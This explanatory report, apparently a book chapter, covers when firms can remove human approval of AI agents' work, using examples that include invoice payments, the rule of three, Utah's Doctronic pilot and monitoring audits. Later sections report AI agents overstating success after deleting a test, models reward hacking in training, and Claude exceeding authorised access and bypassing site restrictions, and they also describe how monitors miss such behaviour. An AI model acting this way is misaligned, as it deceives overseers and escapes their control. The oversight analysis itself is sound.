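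The order of the steps also matters. In another example, the AI does none of the work when four steps alternate between easy and hard, but chaining the two easy steps becomes worthwhile once they are next to each other. A company can therefore trigger a jump by rearranging the work, without changing the AI.

Demirer and colleagues compare the model with data on which tasks people give to AI. AI does adjacent steps more often than expected by chance, and similar steps are more likely to go to AI in workflows where it also does the steps next to them. Both patterns support the idea of chains, although a language model supplied the order of the steps in one of the two datasets. Neither shows a firm changing over time, so the jumps remain a prediction.

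### The HAIF matrix

Companies that can't estimate error and catch rates may prefer a table of categories. *HAIF*, the Human–AI Integration Framework (Bara, 2026), proposes rating a task on four things: how well defined its inputs and expected output are (*structure*), how feasible it is to check the output (*verifiability*), what happens if the output is wrong (*consequence*), and the quality the AI has shown on this type of task (*demonstrated capability*).

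The ratings place a task in one of four tiers. At Tier 1 the AI assists a person, and at Tier 2 a person reviews every output before use. At Tier 3 people check a sample afterwards, starting at 20% if the team has no data. At Tier 4 the AI works alone within set limits, with periodic audits. The framework rules out AI for some tasks.

| Structure / verifiability / capability | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
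|---|---|---|---|
| High / high / mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High / high / established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High / medium / established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium / medium / established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium / medium / emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Low structure or low verifiability | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Unproven capability | Tier 1 pilot | Tier 1 pilot | No AI |

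Suppose an agent with a mature record handles a $200 invoice for office supplies that matches its order and delivery record. The invoice has high structure and high verifiability, but Bara classes financial errors as high consequence, so it belongs in Tier 2 and the clerk must review it. Under the cost rule, the company should remove that review because it costs $2 and prevents 80 cents of losses.

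The cost rule gives the better answer here, because the word "financial" covers both a $200 mistake and a $2 million one. A medium consequence rating would put the same invoice in Tier 3, and a low rating would put it in Tier 4. The company should therefore define the consequence ratings by dollar amount before it uses the matrix for payments.

The matrix works better for the $3,000 consultancy invoice. Low verifiability means the AI can at most assist a person, or can't take part at all if the consequence is high. The cost rule does not include this option. The company could use the matrix to exclude tasks that nobody can check, then use the cost rule to set value limits for the rest. Bara has not tested the framework in the field and describes its thresholds as estimates that need calibration.

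### Approvals that fail the cost rule

Reviewing small invoices may have benefits that the cost rule doesn't count, such as maintaining skill. A clerk who stops seeing routine invoices may become worse at judging unusual ones. But approving an agent's work isn't the same as doing it. In Bara's fictional example, a developer who reviews AI-written software tests remarks on not having written one from scratch in three months. The solution in that example is to schedule some work without AI, and the invoice company could do the same by having clerks process a few dozen invoices a month themselves.

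Approvals also produce data on errors. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) makes safe automation depend on experts' evaluations of the AI's answers, and derives a minimum for the human effort required. The $500 limit also depends on people checking the agent's work. If the agent's error rate rose to 3%, the limit should fall to $167, but a company that never looked at small invoices might not notice the increase in errors.

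An audit can supply better data for less money. Reviewing all 6,000 small invoices costs $7,200 a month more than it saves, while auditing 300 of them for 15 minutes each has a net cost of at most $3,000. The audit should also find errors that the clerk misses in a three-minute review, which approval records don't include. The sample should include invoices that seem safe, because they may still contain errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food-assistance payments, includes some types of error that the AI can't detect at all. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by adding ordinary reviews.

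Audits can also keep reviewers attentive. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that no payment based only on observed accuracy can sustain effort at a limited cost as AI improves. Their alternative adds "sentinel" audits and keeps effort above a chosen level at a cost that doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests planting errors among the remaining approvals, partly to maintain reviewers' skills.

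The third benefit is a clear record of who is responsible. An approval attaches a name to each payment, but a clerk who catches 40% of errors may be taking the blame for a decision that the agent effectively made. Bara requires a named person to be accountable for every AI output at every tier, but at the higher tiers that person can check that the monitoring worked instead of reviewing each output. The company could make its finance manager accountable for all payments under $500 and allow the manager to lower the limit.

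Audits are a poor substitute for approvals when the harm is irreversible, because they come after the action. Data protection law can also require a person to be involved in each case for decisions such as hiring, even if each review would save little, and audits can't provide that.

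## Setting the evidence required before approval is removed

The cost rule depends on the agent's error rate, which a company can only estimate by checking a sample of cases. Before removing an approval, the company has to decide how many cases to check and how many errors to accept. Some published schemes specify both, but their samples are often too small to justify removing the approval.

### Four trust tiers

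*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) sets out four tiers of autonomy for agents that help release software. At T0 the agent only recommends, and at T1 it acts once a person approves. At T2 it acts alone within narrow limits. For example, it can withdraw a faulty new version while that version receives at most 20% of traffic. At T3 it has full freedom to act, subject to continuous audit and a kill switch. T0 and T1 match the recommendation and approval stages, T2 is an exception stage for a few actions, and T3 is close to the automated stage.

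Each move up has a numerical threshold. The last column gives the 95% interval for the agent's true rate if it only just passes.

| Move | Requirement | Lowest passing result | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 to T1 | 85% accuracy over 30 recommendations | 26 of 30 | 70% to 95% |
| T1 to T2 | 90% agreement with approvers over 50 actions | 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| T2 to T3 | 95% success over 100 deployments, with no policy violations | 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% |

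An agent that is right only 80% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of passing the first test. That matters little because a person still approves every action at T1, but the later thresholds matter more. An agent with no policy violations in 100 deployments could still have a violation rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, a team that releases software three times a day would have one violation about every 11 days.

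In their case study, Baqar and colleagues moved an agent through the tiers on a schedule, with two weeks at T0, two at T1 and four at T2. They describe the results as anonymised or simulated, and the figures conflict. The table lists one blocked policy violation and 85.2% accuracy, while the text reports no violations and 87.5% accuracy. A team that adopts these tiers should decide beforehand whether an attempt blocked by the safeguards counts as a violation, because that could determine whether the agent reaches T3.

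Other schemes state their criteria only in words, which makes it hard to say when an agent has failed to meet them. HAIF lets an AI move up only after it has shown its capability at a lower tier. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, want convincing evidence of safe and stable behaviour before a medical AI takes any direct part in operations. They also point out that acceptable average quality can hide dangerous errors in high-risk cases. The trust tiers therefore need a separate threshold for serious errors, because, apart from policy violations, they count a failure that delays a release by a minute the same as one that deletes customers' data.

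### The rule of three

Serious errors should be rare, so the company will often find none in its sample. Suppose the agent makes a serious error with probability *p* on each case, independently of the others. The chance of *n* cases without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

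| Checked cases with no serious error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors this allows in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The company needs about 3,000 clean cases to show that the serious-error rate is below 0.1%. If it finds one error, it needs about 4,750 cases in total, and if it finds two, it needs about 6,300. A case counts as clean only if somebody checked it and found it right, so it isn't enough that the supplier didn't complain.

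The cost rule indicates which error rate the company has to rule out. Approval stops paying for itself when the error rate falls below *r* / (*c·L*), where *r* is the cost of a review, *c* the clerk's catch rate and *L* the loss from an error. By the rule of three, the number of clean cases needed to show this is about

*n* = 3·*c·L* / *r*.

At the invoice company's US branch, a review costs $2 and the clerk catches 40% of errors. To justify removing approval for small invoices, which average $200, the error rate has to be below 2.5%, and 120 cases without an error are enough to show that. Larger invoices, which average $3,000, require 1,800 such cases. Changes of bank details that put $30,000 at risk would require 18,000. Few companies see that many changes in a decade, so the branch should keep approval for them.

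Requiring a sample with no errors can also reject a good agent. The branch's agent is wrong on 1% of invoices, well under the 2.5% limit, but it has only a 30% chance of getting 120 small invoices in a row right. The branch could instead check 500 invoices and allow up to six errors. Passing this test gives the same 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2.5%, and an agent with a 1% error rate passes about three times in four.

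### When a clean run misleads

All these figures hold only if future cases resemble the ones in the sample. Three thousand clean invoices from existing suppliers are weak evidence of how the agent will handle new suppliers, or a fraudster who studies how it reads documents. They are also weak evidence of how it handles any small group within the sample. If only 30 of the 3,000 came from consultants, the upper limit on the error rate for consultants' invoices is nearly 10%.

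The agent can also change. When a supplier replaces the underlying AI model, the old results come from a different agent. The company can run the new model on invoices it has already checked, which takes little work because it knows the right answers, and then check a fresh sample before relying on the results. Performance can also decline without an update, because the systems and data around the agent change. Baqar and colleagues warn that this drift may be detectable within months.

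Checking the results repeatedly can also raise the risk of removing approval too early. Suppose the company restarts its count after every serious error and removes approval as soon as it reaches 3,000 clean cases in a row. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, but it will eventually pass, after an average of about 19,000 cases, or two months of invoices. The company should therefore fix the number of cases and the permitted errors before it starts. If it wants to allow up to three attempts, it can keep the overall risk of passing such an agent at 5% by requiring about 4,100 clean cases in each.

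The most serious weakness may be that the reviewer misses errors. If the reviewer catches a share *c* of errors and finds none in *n* cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 / (*c·n*). With a catch rate of 40%, 3,000 apparently clean cases show only that the error rate is below 0.25%, and the company would need 7,500 to show that it is below 0.1%.

Baqar and colleagues' second threshold is especially vulnerable to inattentive reviewers, because it measures how often the agent and the people approving its actions agree. The less carefully those people check, the sooner the agent can act without approval. The 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users would meet the 90% threshold, even though most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

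A poor reviewer can also keep a good agent from passing. Suppose an agent is right on 95% of yes-or-no decisions and its reviewer on 90%, with independent errors. They agree only 86% of the time, so the agent fails the threshold even though it is more accurate than the reviewer. Agreement is better evidence if an expert decides each sampled case before seeing the agent's answer, and a second expert settles the disagreements.

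### Using expert evaluations to choose what to release

A company can also use expert checks to find out how much of the work it can safely release. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, from November 2026, does this for a workflow with two AI models. One model, the generator, proposes an answer, and the other, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. If the score is too low, the generator revises its answer.

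The method chooses a minimum score and a maximum number of attempts. The workflow releases the first answer that reaches the minimum score, and sends the task to an expert if no attempt does. The company decides the highest error rate it will accept among released answers, and the risk it will accept that the chosen settings will exceed that rate. In the main experiment, these limits were 5% and 10%, respectively.

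1. The company lists the candidate settings. The experiment used minimum scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, each with a limit of one to ten attempts, which makes 30 candidates.
2. It runs the workflow on a series of pilot tasks, picking one of the three minimum scores at random for each. An expert judges the first answer that reaches the score. If no answer does, the company records that, but no expert is needed.
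3. It stops after a number of expert judgements that it fixed in advance.
4. For each candidate, it counts the answers those settings would have released and the errors among them. It then calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were 5%. If this is unlikely enough, the candidate passes.
5. It chooses the passing candidate that releases the largest share of tasks. If none passes, experts continue to handle every task.

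One judgement can count towards several candidates. For example, an answer that reaches the minimum score on the third attempt is evidence about every limit of three attempts or more.

If a candidate releases *R* answers with no errors, the probability in step 4 is 0.95ᴿ, which is the calculation behind the rule of three. A candidate tested alone would pass with 45 error-free answers. But testing 30 candidates gives 30 chances for one to pass by luck, so the method sets a stricter standard. A candidate that allows all ten attempts is sure to pass with 88 error-free answers.

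With at least 90% probability, the chosen settings keep the error rate among released answers at or below 5%. This guarantee holds even if the verifier's scores are unreliable, but it requires the two models to stay the same and new tasks to resemble the pilot tasks. It also assumes that the experts' judgements are correct.

The main experiment used 8,495 questions about financial reports. Benchmark answers and a corrected grading program largely replaced the experts. The generator's accuracy rose from 54% on the first attempt to 89% on the tenth, so releasing every answer would have exceeded the 5% limit. The table compares the method with simpler rules that rely on the verifier without expert judgements.

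| Rule | Share of questions released | Errors among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Method, 1,000 judgements | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Method, 3,000 judgements | 17.5% | 1.2% |
| Method, 5,000 judgements | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Three perfect scores in a row | 1.3% | 0% |

The method's figures are averages over 30 repetitions, but the results of individual repetitions were almost all-or-nothing. With 1,000 judgements, no candidate passed in 27 of the repetitions. In the other three, the method chose a minimum score of 1.00 with ten attempts, which released 25% of the questions. With 5,000 judgements and no change in the AI's capability, it chose those settings in 29 of the 30.

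Although 88 error-free answers are enough, it took thousands of judgements, partly because the looser minimum scores let through far more answers and so use up most of the experts' time. On the paper's figures, fewer than about 130 of the first 1,000 judgements would concern a minimum score of 1.00. Even a good candidate also makes some errors, and each error raises the number of answers required.

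The number of judgements required depends mostly on the gap between the acceptable error rate and the true one, and roughly quadruples when the gap halves. In a simulation with a 10% limit, a workflow with a true error rate of 5% needed 600 judgements to reach its automation target reliably, while one with a rate of 9% needed 16,300. The paper proves that no method can avoid this kind of growth. On a set of harder financial questions, the strictest settings had an error rate of about 1.5%, but 800 judgements were never enough to approve them under a 5% limit. Under a 10% limit, the method approved them in 22 of 30 repetitions.

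For the invoice company, 5,000 judgements at three minutes each would take 250 hours. If the agent could then release a quarter of the 10,000 monthly invoices without approval, the company would save 125 hours a month and make up for the time spent on the judgements in two months. But a 5% error rate is far too high for most payments. With an error limit of 0.1% and the same three minimum scores, a ten-attempt candidate would need about 4,500 clean answers of its own to be sure of passing.

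### Utah's schedule for repeat prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah began testing a staged schedule for renewing prescriptions with a chatbot from the company Doctronic. The chatbot checks a patient's identity and prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and decides whether a renewal is appropriate. It can renew 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, for up to 90 days at a time. It can't start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically don't allow a chatbot to renew prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

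Early news reports overstated how much review the schedule requires. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fortune (2026) gave a similar figure and reported that 10% of later cases would also be checked. The signed terms, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), require review for the first 250 patients across all drugs.

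| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the prescription has gone out |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Phase One is an approval stage. The later phases are exception stages, because the AI still has to pass complex cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor. If the news reports meant the nine drug classes listed in the agreement, their version would have required 2,250 reviews before Phase Two.

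The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in Phase One, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no passing scores. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) later explained that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before Phase Two begins. So 250 patients is a minimum, and the state still has to judge what counts as safe.

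If 250 patients had no serious errors, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the serious error rate at 1.2%. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. In 20,000 renewals, a rate of 1.2% would mean 240 serious errors. If the next 1,000 patients were also free of serious errors, the limit would fall to 0.24%, or 48 errors. The true rate could be far lower than either limit.

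The evidence is much weaker for individual drugs, since 250 patients is little more than one for each drug on the list. If 12 of the patients took blood thinners and the AI handled all 12 correctly, its error rate on blood thinners could still be as high as 22%. Counting by drug class, as the news reports described, would be better because it would give each class its own limit of 1.2%.

About three months into the trial, a status update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It rated the disagreements between the AI and its supervising clinicians as carrying at most a minor-to-moderate risk. An outside test found possible weaknesses to deliberate attempts to mislead the system, though the state thinks its safeguards greatly limit the danger to ordinary patients. The state did not yet have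 robust evidence of benefits.

The lack of incidents is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone, because a clinician had to authorise every renewal. The doctors' disagreements with the AI are better evidence. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to state results published in May and described in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI passed the other 28% to a doctor, TechTarget reported. In 250 cases at those rates, doctors would disagree with about 16 of 180 recommended renewals. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review. The trial was still in Phase One when Fierce Healthcare described these results.

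The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April. It argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical decision, because patients might otherwise stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. It also objected to learning of the agreement only after the system was live. The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the concern about Phase One, but the later phases remove this protection.

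The American College of Physicians argued that agreement rates alone don't establish that the AI is safe to use independently across real patient populations. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune that clinical decisions made without appropriate oversight by a doctor put patients at risk.

Defenders compare the AI with ordinary practice rather than ideal care. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of renewal requests, with limited review of each patient's recent tests or changes in health. If that is the alternative, the AI's long list of questions may be an improvement. But the argument weakens the evidence from Phase One, because the AI's agreement with a doctor who reviews cases quickly proves little. The state could test the comparison by having independent specialists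 judge a mix of AI and human renewals without knowing which are which.

Supporters also argue that the trial's stakes are limited. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, calls the trial a measured step and its safeguards meaningful. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the legal scholar Mello says most of the drugs are low risk, but warns that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to many more.

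Utah has since approved other companies. Legion Health's agreement covers some psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Department of Commerce again starts with a doctor's review of 250 requests. The AI must stop and pass the patient to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or mania. Reviewing 250 requests gives the same 1.2% limit as before, but a missed warning sign could be fatal for these patients. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October the experiment also included Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on. Each company's system needs its own evidence, because Doctronic's results describe only Doctronic's AI.

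### Permits for driverless cars

California removes the human driver from a car in stages too, but requires a separate permit for each. A company first tests with a safety driver, then applies to test without one, and needs a third permit to offer the cars to the public. In April 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars.

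If a car completed 50,000 miles without a crash, the rule of three would put its crash rate below about one per 17,000 miles. That result would be almost no evidence about its death rate, because US roads have only a little over one death per 100 million miles. Showing that a driverless car does no worse would take roughly 250 million miles without a death, which no company could drive before removing the safety driver.

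Regulators therefore have to use more frequent events as early evidence, such as minor collisions and times when a safety driver takes over. Utah could do the same with disagreements that doctors rate as more than minor, by setting a maximum acceptable rate before Phase One ends. Neither measure is a perfect guide to rare disasters, since fatal errors may have different causes from less serious ones.

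## Supervising the work afterwards and restoring approval

No affordable test can rule out rare errors in advance, so a company that stops requiring a clerk's approval needs other ways to find them and a way to restore that approval.

Four controls can replace the clerk's approval. An automatic check runs before each payment and blocks it if, for example, the bank account doesn't match the supplier's record. A limit caps the value or number of payments the agent can make in a day. An alert warns a person about an unusual change, such as a jump in payments to new suppliers. An audit is a careful check of a sample of finished cases.

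Automatic checks only catch the faults they can recognise. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test showing that the company's automated code reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. Those bugs had got past Anthropic's engineers, so they were probably harder to spot than most. The invoice company could test a proposed check in the same way on last year's bad payments, and on some good payments to see how many it would wrongly block.

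A daily payment limit restricts losses even if an error goes undetected. The invoice company's agent pays about £190,000 a day without human involvement. If it can't exceed £250,000 a day, a fault that lasts 20 working days costs at most £5 million, and one that somebody finds within five days costs at most £1.25 million. Alerts can help people find a fault sooner, but they respond to changes, so they may miss one that has been there from the start.

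### How much an audit finds

If a share *p* of invoices is wrong, the chance that a random audit of *n* invoices includes at least one error is about

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose 50 of the company's 10,000 monthly invoices (0.5%) are wrong. An audit of 200 has about a 63% chance of including at least one of them, so even a perfect auditor would find nothing in more than a third of months. By the rule of three, the company would need to audit about 600 invoices to raise the chance to 95%.

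The company can find more of the costly errors by auditing a larger share of large payments. Suppose 500 of the invoices average £20,000 and the other 9,500 average £400. Five of the large invoices and 45 of the small ones are wrong, and the company loses the full amount on each wrong invoice. The table compares two ways to choose 200 invoices to audit.

| | 200 at random | 100 large and 100 small |
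|---|---|---|
| Large invoices audited | About 10 | 100 |
| Chance of including a large error | 10% | 67% |
| Chance of including a small error | 60% | 38% |
| Average value of the wrong payments included | £2,400 | £20,200 |

To estimate the overall error rate from the weighted audit, the auditor has to count each error on a large invoice as five errors and each error on a small one as 95, since each sampled invoice represents that many. If the auditor finds two errors, both on large invoices, the estimate is 10 errors in 10,000, or 0.1%. Dividing two by the sample size of 200 would give 1%, which is ten times too high.

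Weighting by value leaves out changes of bank details, so the company should audit those separately. Fraudsters may also learn that small invoices get less attention, which is a reason to keep checking some of those invoices at random.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested targeted audits on AI models being trained on programming problems they could pass by cheating. Targeted audits eliminated the cheating within about ten training steps. With random audits on the same budget, the models still cheated in 36% to 52% of attempts late in training, compared with 53% without audits. But these models were learning from penalties, and an invoice agent won't improve after an audit unless somebody changes it.

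An audit can't find errors in records it leaves out. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The invoice company could reduce this risk by drawing its sample from bank statements, which include payments missing from the agent's log.

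Auditors also shouldn't rely on the agent's account of its own work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that said it had converted a set of software tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. Zhang found severe cases of overstated success in 1.8% of sessions in a public dataset, but in only 0.1% of sessions at Zhang's organisation, Transluce. A supplier's published error rate may therefore be a poor guide to the rate a particular customer will see.

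### What Anthropic's monitoring figures show

Anthropic has published figures on how it supervises its own agents in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also contains its index of AI-led work. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026.

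One monitor checks actions before the agents carry them out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Another monitor examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

The first monitor stopped about 21,000 actions in the month, and people read only one in 2,000 of the transcripts that the second one flags. If 500 of a week's flagged transcripts contained serious problems, people would see at most a tenth of those, so supervision depends heavily on how well the software ranks the flagged transcripts.

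But we can't tell from the figures how many harmful actions got through, because a low block rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate. If all 21,000 blocked actions were harmful, a monitor that catches 99% of harmful actions would have missed about 210, while one that catches half would have missed 21,000. Some of the blocks may also have been false alarms.

According to PyTorchKR, outsiders verifying the monitoring would need to know how often it detects known misbehaviour, and independent testers would have to try to defeat it. Anthropic describes its own evaluation of its after-the-fact monitoring in its August *Risk Report* (2026). It also plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data.

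Anthropic says its monitoring covers 100% of agent activity on the platform, but a check can be switched off without anyone noticing. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a failure in a separate Anthropic system, where filters for bioweapons content were off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. The setting that disabled blocking had also disabled the logs of suspicious exchanges. A later review found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help. The invoice company could test each check daily by planting a bad payment, and treat a missing alarm as a fault in the check.

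### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month. The assistant resolved queries in under two minutes, down from 11, and matched human staff on customer satisfaction. In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. The assistant still handled most chats, so Klarna had improved the exception stage rather than returned to human approval.

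In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had not properly assessed whether it needed the roles, and let the staff keep their jobs. Overtime and waiting times would have been better indicators than the apparent drop in calls.

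*The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Ford put 350 experienced engineers back on vehicle quality in June 2026, after handing many of the checks to automated systems. Ford executive Charles Poon said the company had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and giving it Ford's design requirements would produce a high-quality product. This was an assumption about the system rather than a measurement of its results. That same week, Ford came top among mainstream brands in a major survey of new-car quality. If the engineers only returned in June, their work can't explain the ranking, because customers had already bought the surveyed cars.

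Companies can also withdraw a single permission. In October 2026, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal, so the company acted before serious harm occurred.

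It is hard to say how common reversals are. Illingworth reports that 32% of US managers have rehired for a role they cut because of AI. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies, about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. This figure includes companies that regretted the decision but didn't rehire, so it overstates how many changed course. Hiring also isn't always a sign that automation failed. IBM is tripling its graduate recruitment even though its human resources agent answers 94% of queries.

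### Writing the rule for going back

Before a company removes human approval, it should decide when it would restore it, because the savings will later make it tempting to explain problems away. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi argues that AI companies tend not to keep their advance commitments when the event they were written for arrives. Thezvi accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants a much higher bar for changing them in response to a pending event.

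The invoice company's register could contain a rule like this: "Return payments to the approval stage if a monthly audit of 200 random invoices finds six or more errors, if the agent sends any payment to a fraudulent account, or if a daily test payment fails to raise an alarm. The finance controller makes the change the same day. Any exception needs the finance director's written reasons and expires after a week."

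The person who decides whether to restore approval should not be responsible for the savings from automation. Klarna's experience shows how cost can dominate such decisions. One person should be able to restore approval immediately, but removing it again should require a second person's agreement. The rule should also specify what happens to payments already in progress. In this company, the controller could hold the six o'clock batch until someone has checked it.

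Restoring approval also requires enough people, and the company's one clerk has time to check only about a third of the invoices properly. The company could restore approval for only the 500 largest invoices, which would take 25 hours, and hold the riskiest of the others until trained staff from another department can help. It could also run a practice day every few months to check that those staff still have working logins and can spot an error planted as a test.

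Rehiring people after they have left can be slow and expensive. *AI Rebounding* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a survey of 2,036 US and UK workers by the talent assessment company SHL. Among those whose employers had replaced them with AI and then asked them back, just over half wanted a substantial pay rise before returning, and 42% wanted assurances about job security. This is another reason to have clerks keep processing some invoices themselves.

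### Why the two thresholds should differ

If the same threshold is used to remove and restore approval, chance alone can make a workflow switch back and forth between stages. Suppose the company audits 200 random invoices a month, removing approval if it finds no more than two errors and restoring it if it finds three or more. An agent with a constant error rate of 1% would fail about a third of these audits, and the workflow would change stage about five times a year.

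Under the rule in the register, six errors in a monthly audit restore human approval. An agent with a 1% error rate would reach that number by chance only about once every five years. If its error rate rose to 5%, the first monthly audit after the rise would have a 94% chance of restoring approval.

The gap between the thresholds means that a moderate decline can go unnoticed for longer. At a 2% error rate, the agent would continue without approval for nearly five months on average. The company could add a second trigger based on the total over three months. A single serious error, such as a payment to a fraudster, is enough reason to restore approval while somebody investigates, even though it is weak evidence of the average error rate.

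It makes sense to restore approval on suspicion but to remove it again only on strong evidence. Restoring it unnecessarily wastes some clerical time and delays some payments, while removing it too early can let losses continue until someone notices. After restoring approval, the company should find and fix the cause of the problem, then put the agent through a fresh test of the kind it first had to pass. A single good month isn't enough, since even an agent with a 2% error rate has about a one-in-four chance of making two or fewer errors in 200 invoices.

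## Rating how much of an organisation's work AI leads

A company can know which stage its invoice workflow has reached without knowing how much of its overall work AI leads. To find out, it can list its tasks, weight them, and rate each one on a scale such as Epoch AI's. It can later repeat the ratings with the same list and weights, together called a *task basket*. AI companies have published the most about this, partly because outsiders want to know how much AI already contributes to building its own successors.

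### Listing and weighting the tasks

The tasks have to be specific enough to rate. Epoch AI wrote its own list of AI research tasks because O*NET, the US database of occupations, is too vague. One of O*NET's tasks for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe most of the job. Epoch AI splits a task in two if AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. By that rule, the invoice company should list routine payments separately from contract disputes.

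The choice of weights can change the result completely. Suppose the company's finance department has five tasks.

| Task | Monthly hours if people did everything | Hours staff spend now | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing invoices | 600 | 25 | 4 |
| Answering suppliers' questions | 150 | 80 | 3 |
| Closing the monthly accounts | 120 | 100 | 2 |
| Chasing late customers | 80 | 10 | 4 |
| Setting the budget | 50 | 50 | 1 |

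AI leads two of the five tasks, or 40%. It leads 68% of the work (680 of 1,000 hours) if tasks are weighted by the hours people would need without AI, and 13% (35 of 265 hours) if they are weighted by the hours staff spend now. The last figure is the least useful, because a task counts for less as AI takes it over. The company should weight tasks by the hours people would need without AI and keep those weights fixed.

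Hours don't measure importance, since a bad budget could cost more than a year of late payments. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report, which studies how people use Claude, weights each task by its importance to the job and by Claude's success rate to estimate how much of an occupation Claude could perform. The estimate measures capability, but a company could also weight its own basket by importance and publish the result alongside the one weighted by hours.

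Reporting the share of work at each level is also better than reporting an average rating. A department with every task at level 3 has the same average as one with half its work at level 1 and half at level 5, but AI leads none of the work in the first department and at least half in the second.

### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic published an index of its own research and development in September 2026, using Epoch AI's levels. It built the index in five steps.

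1. It sampled 20% of the relevant staff for each week of July and drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It arranged the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 nodes. The most detailed level has 378 categories, according to IT之家, or one for every 40 sampled tasks.
3. It froze this basket so that later ratings would cover the same work.
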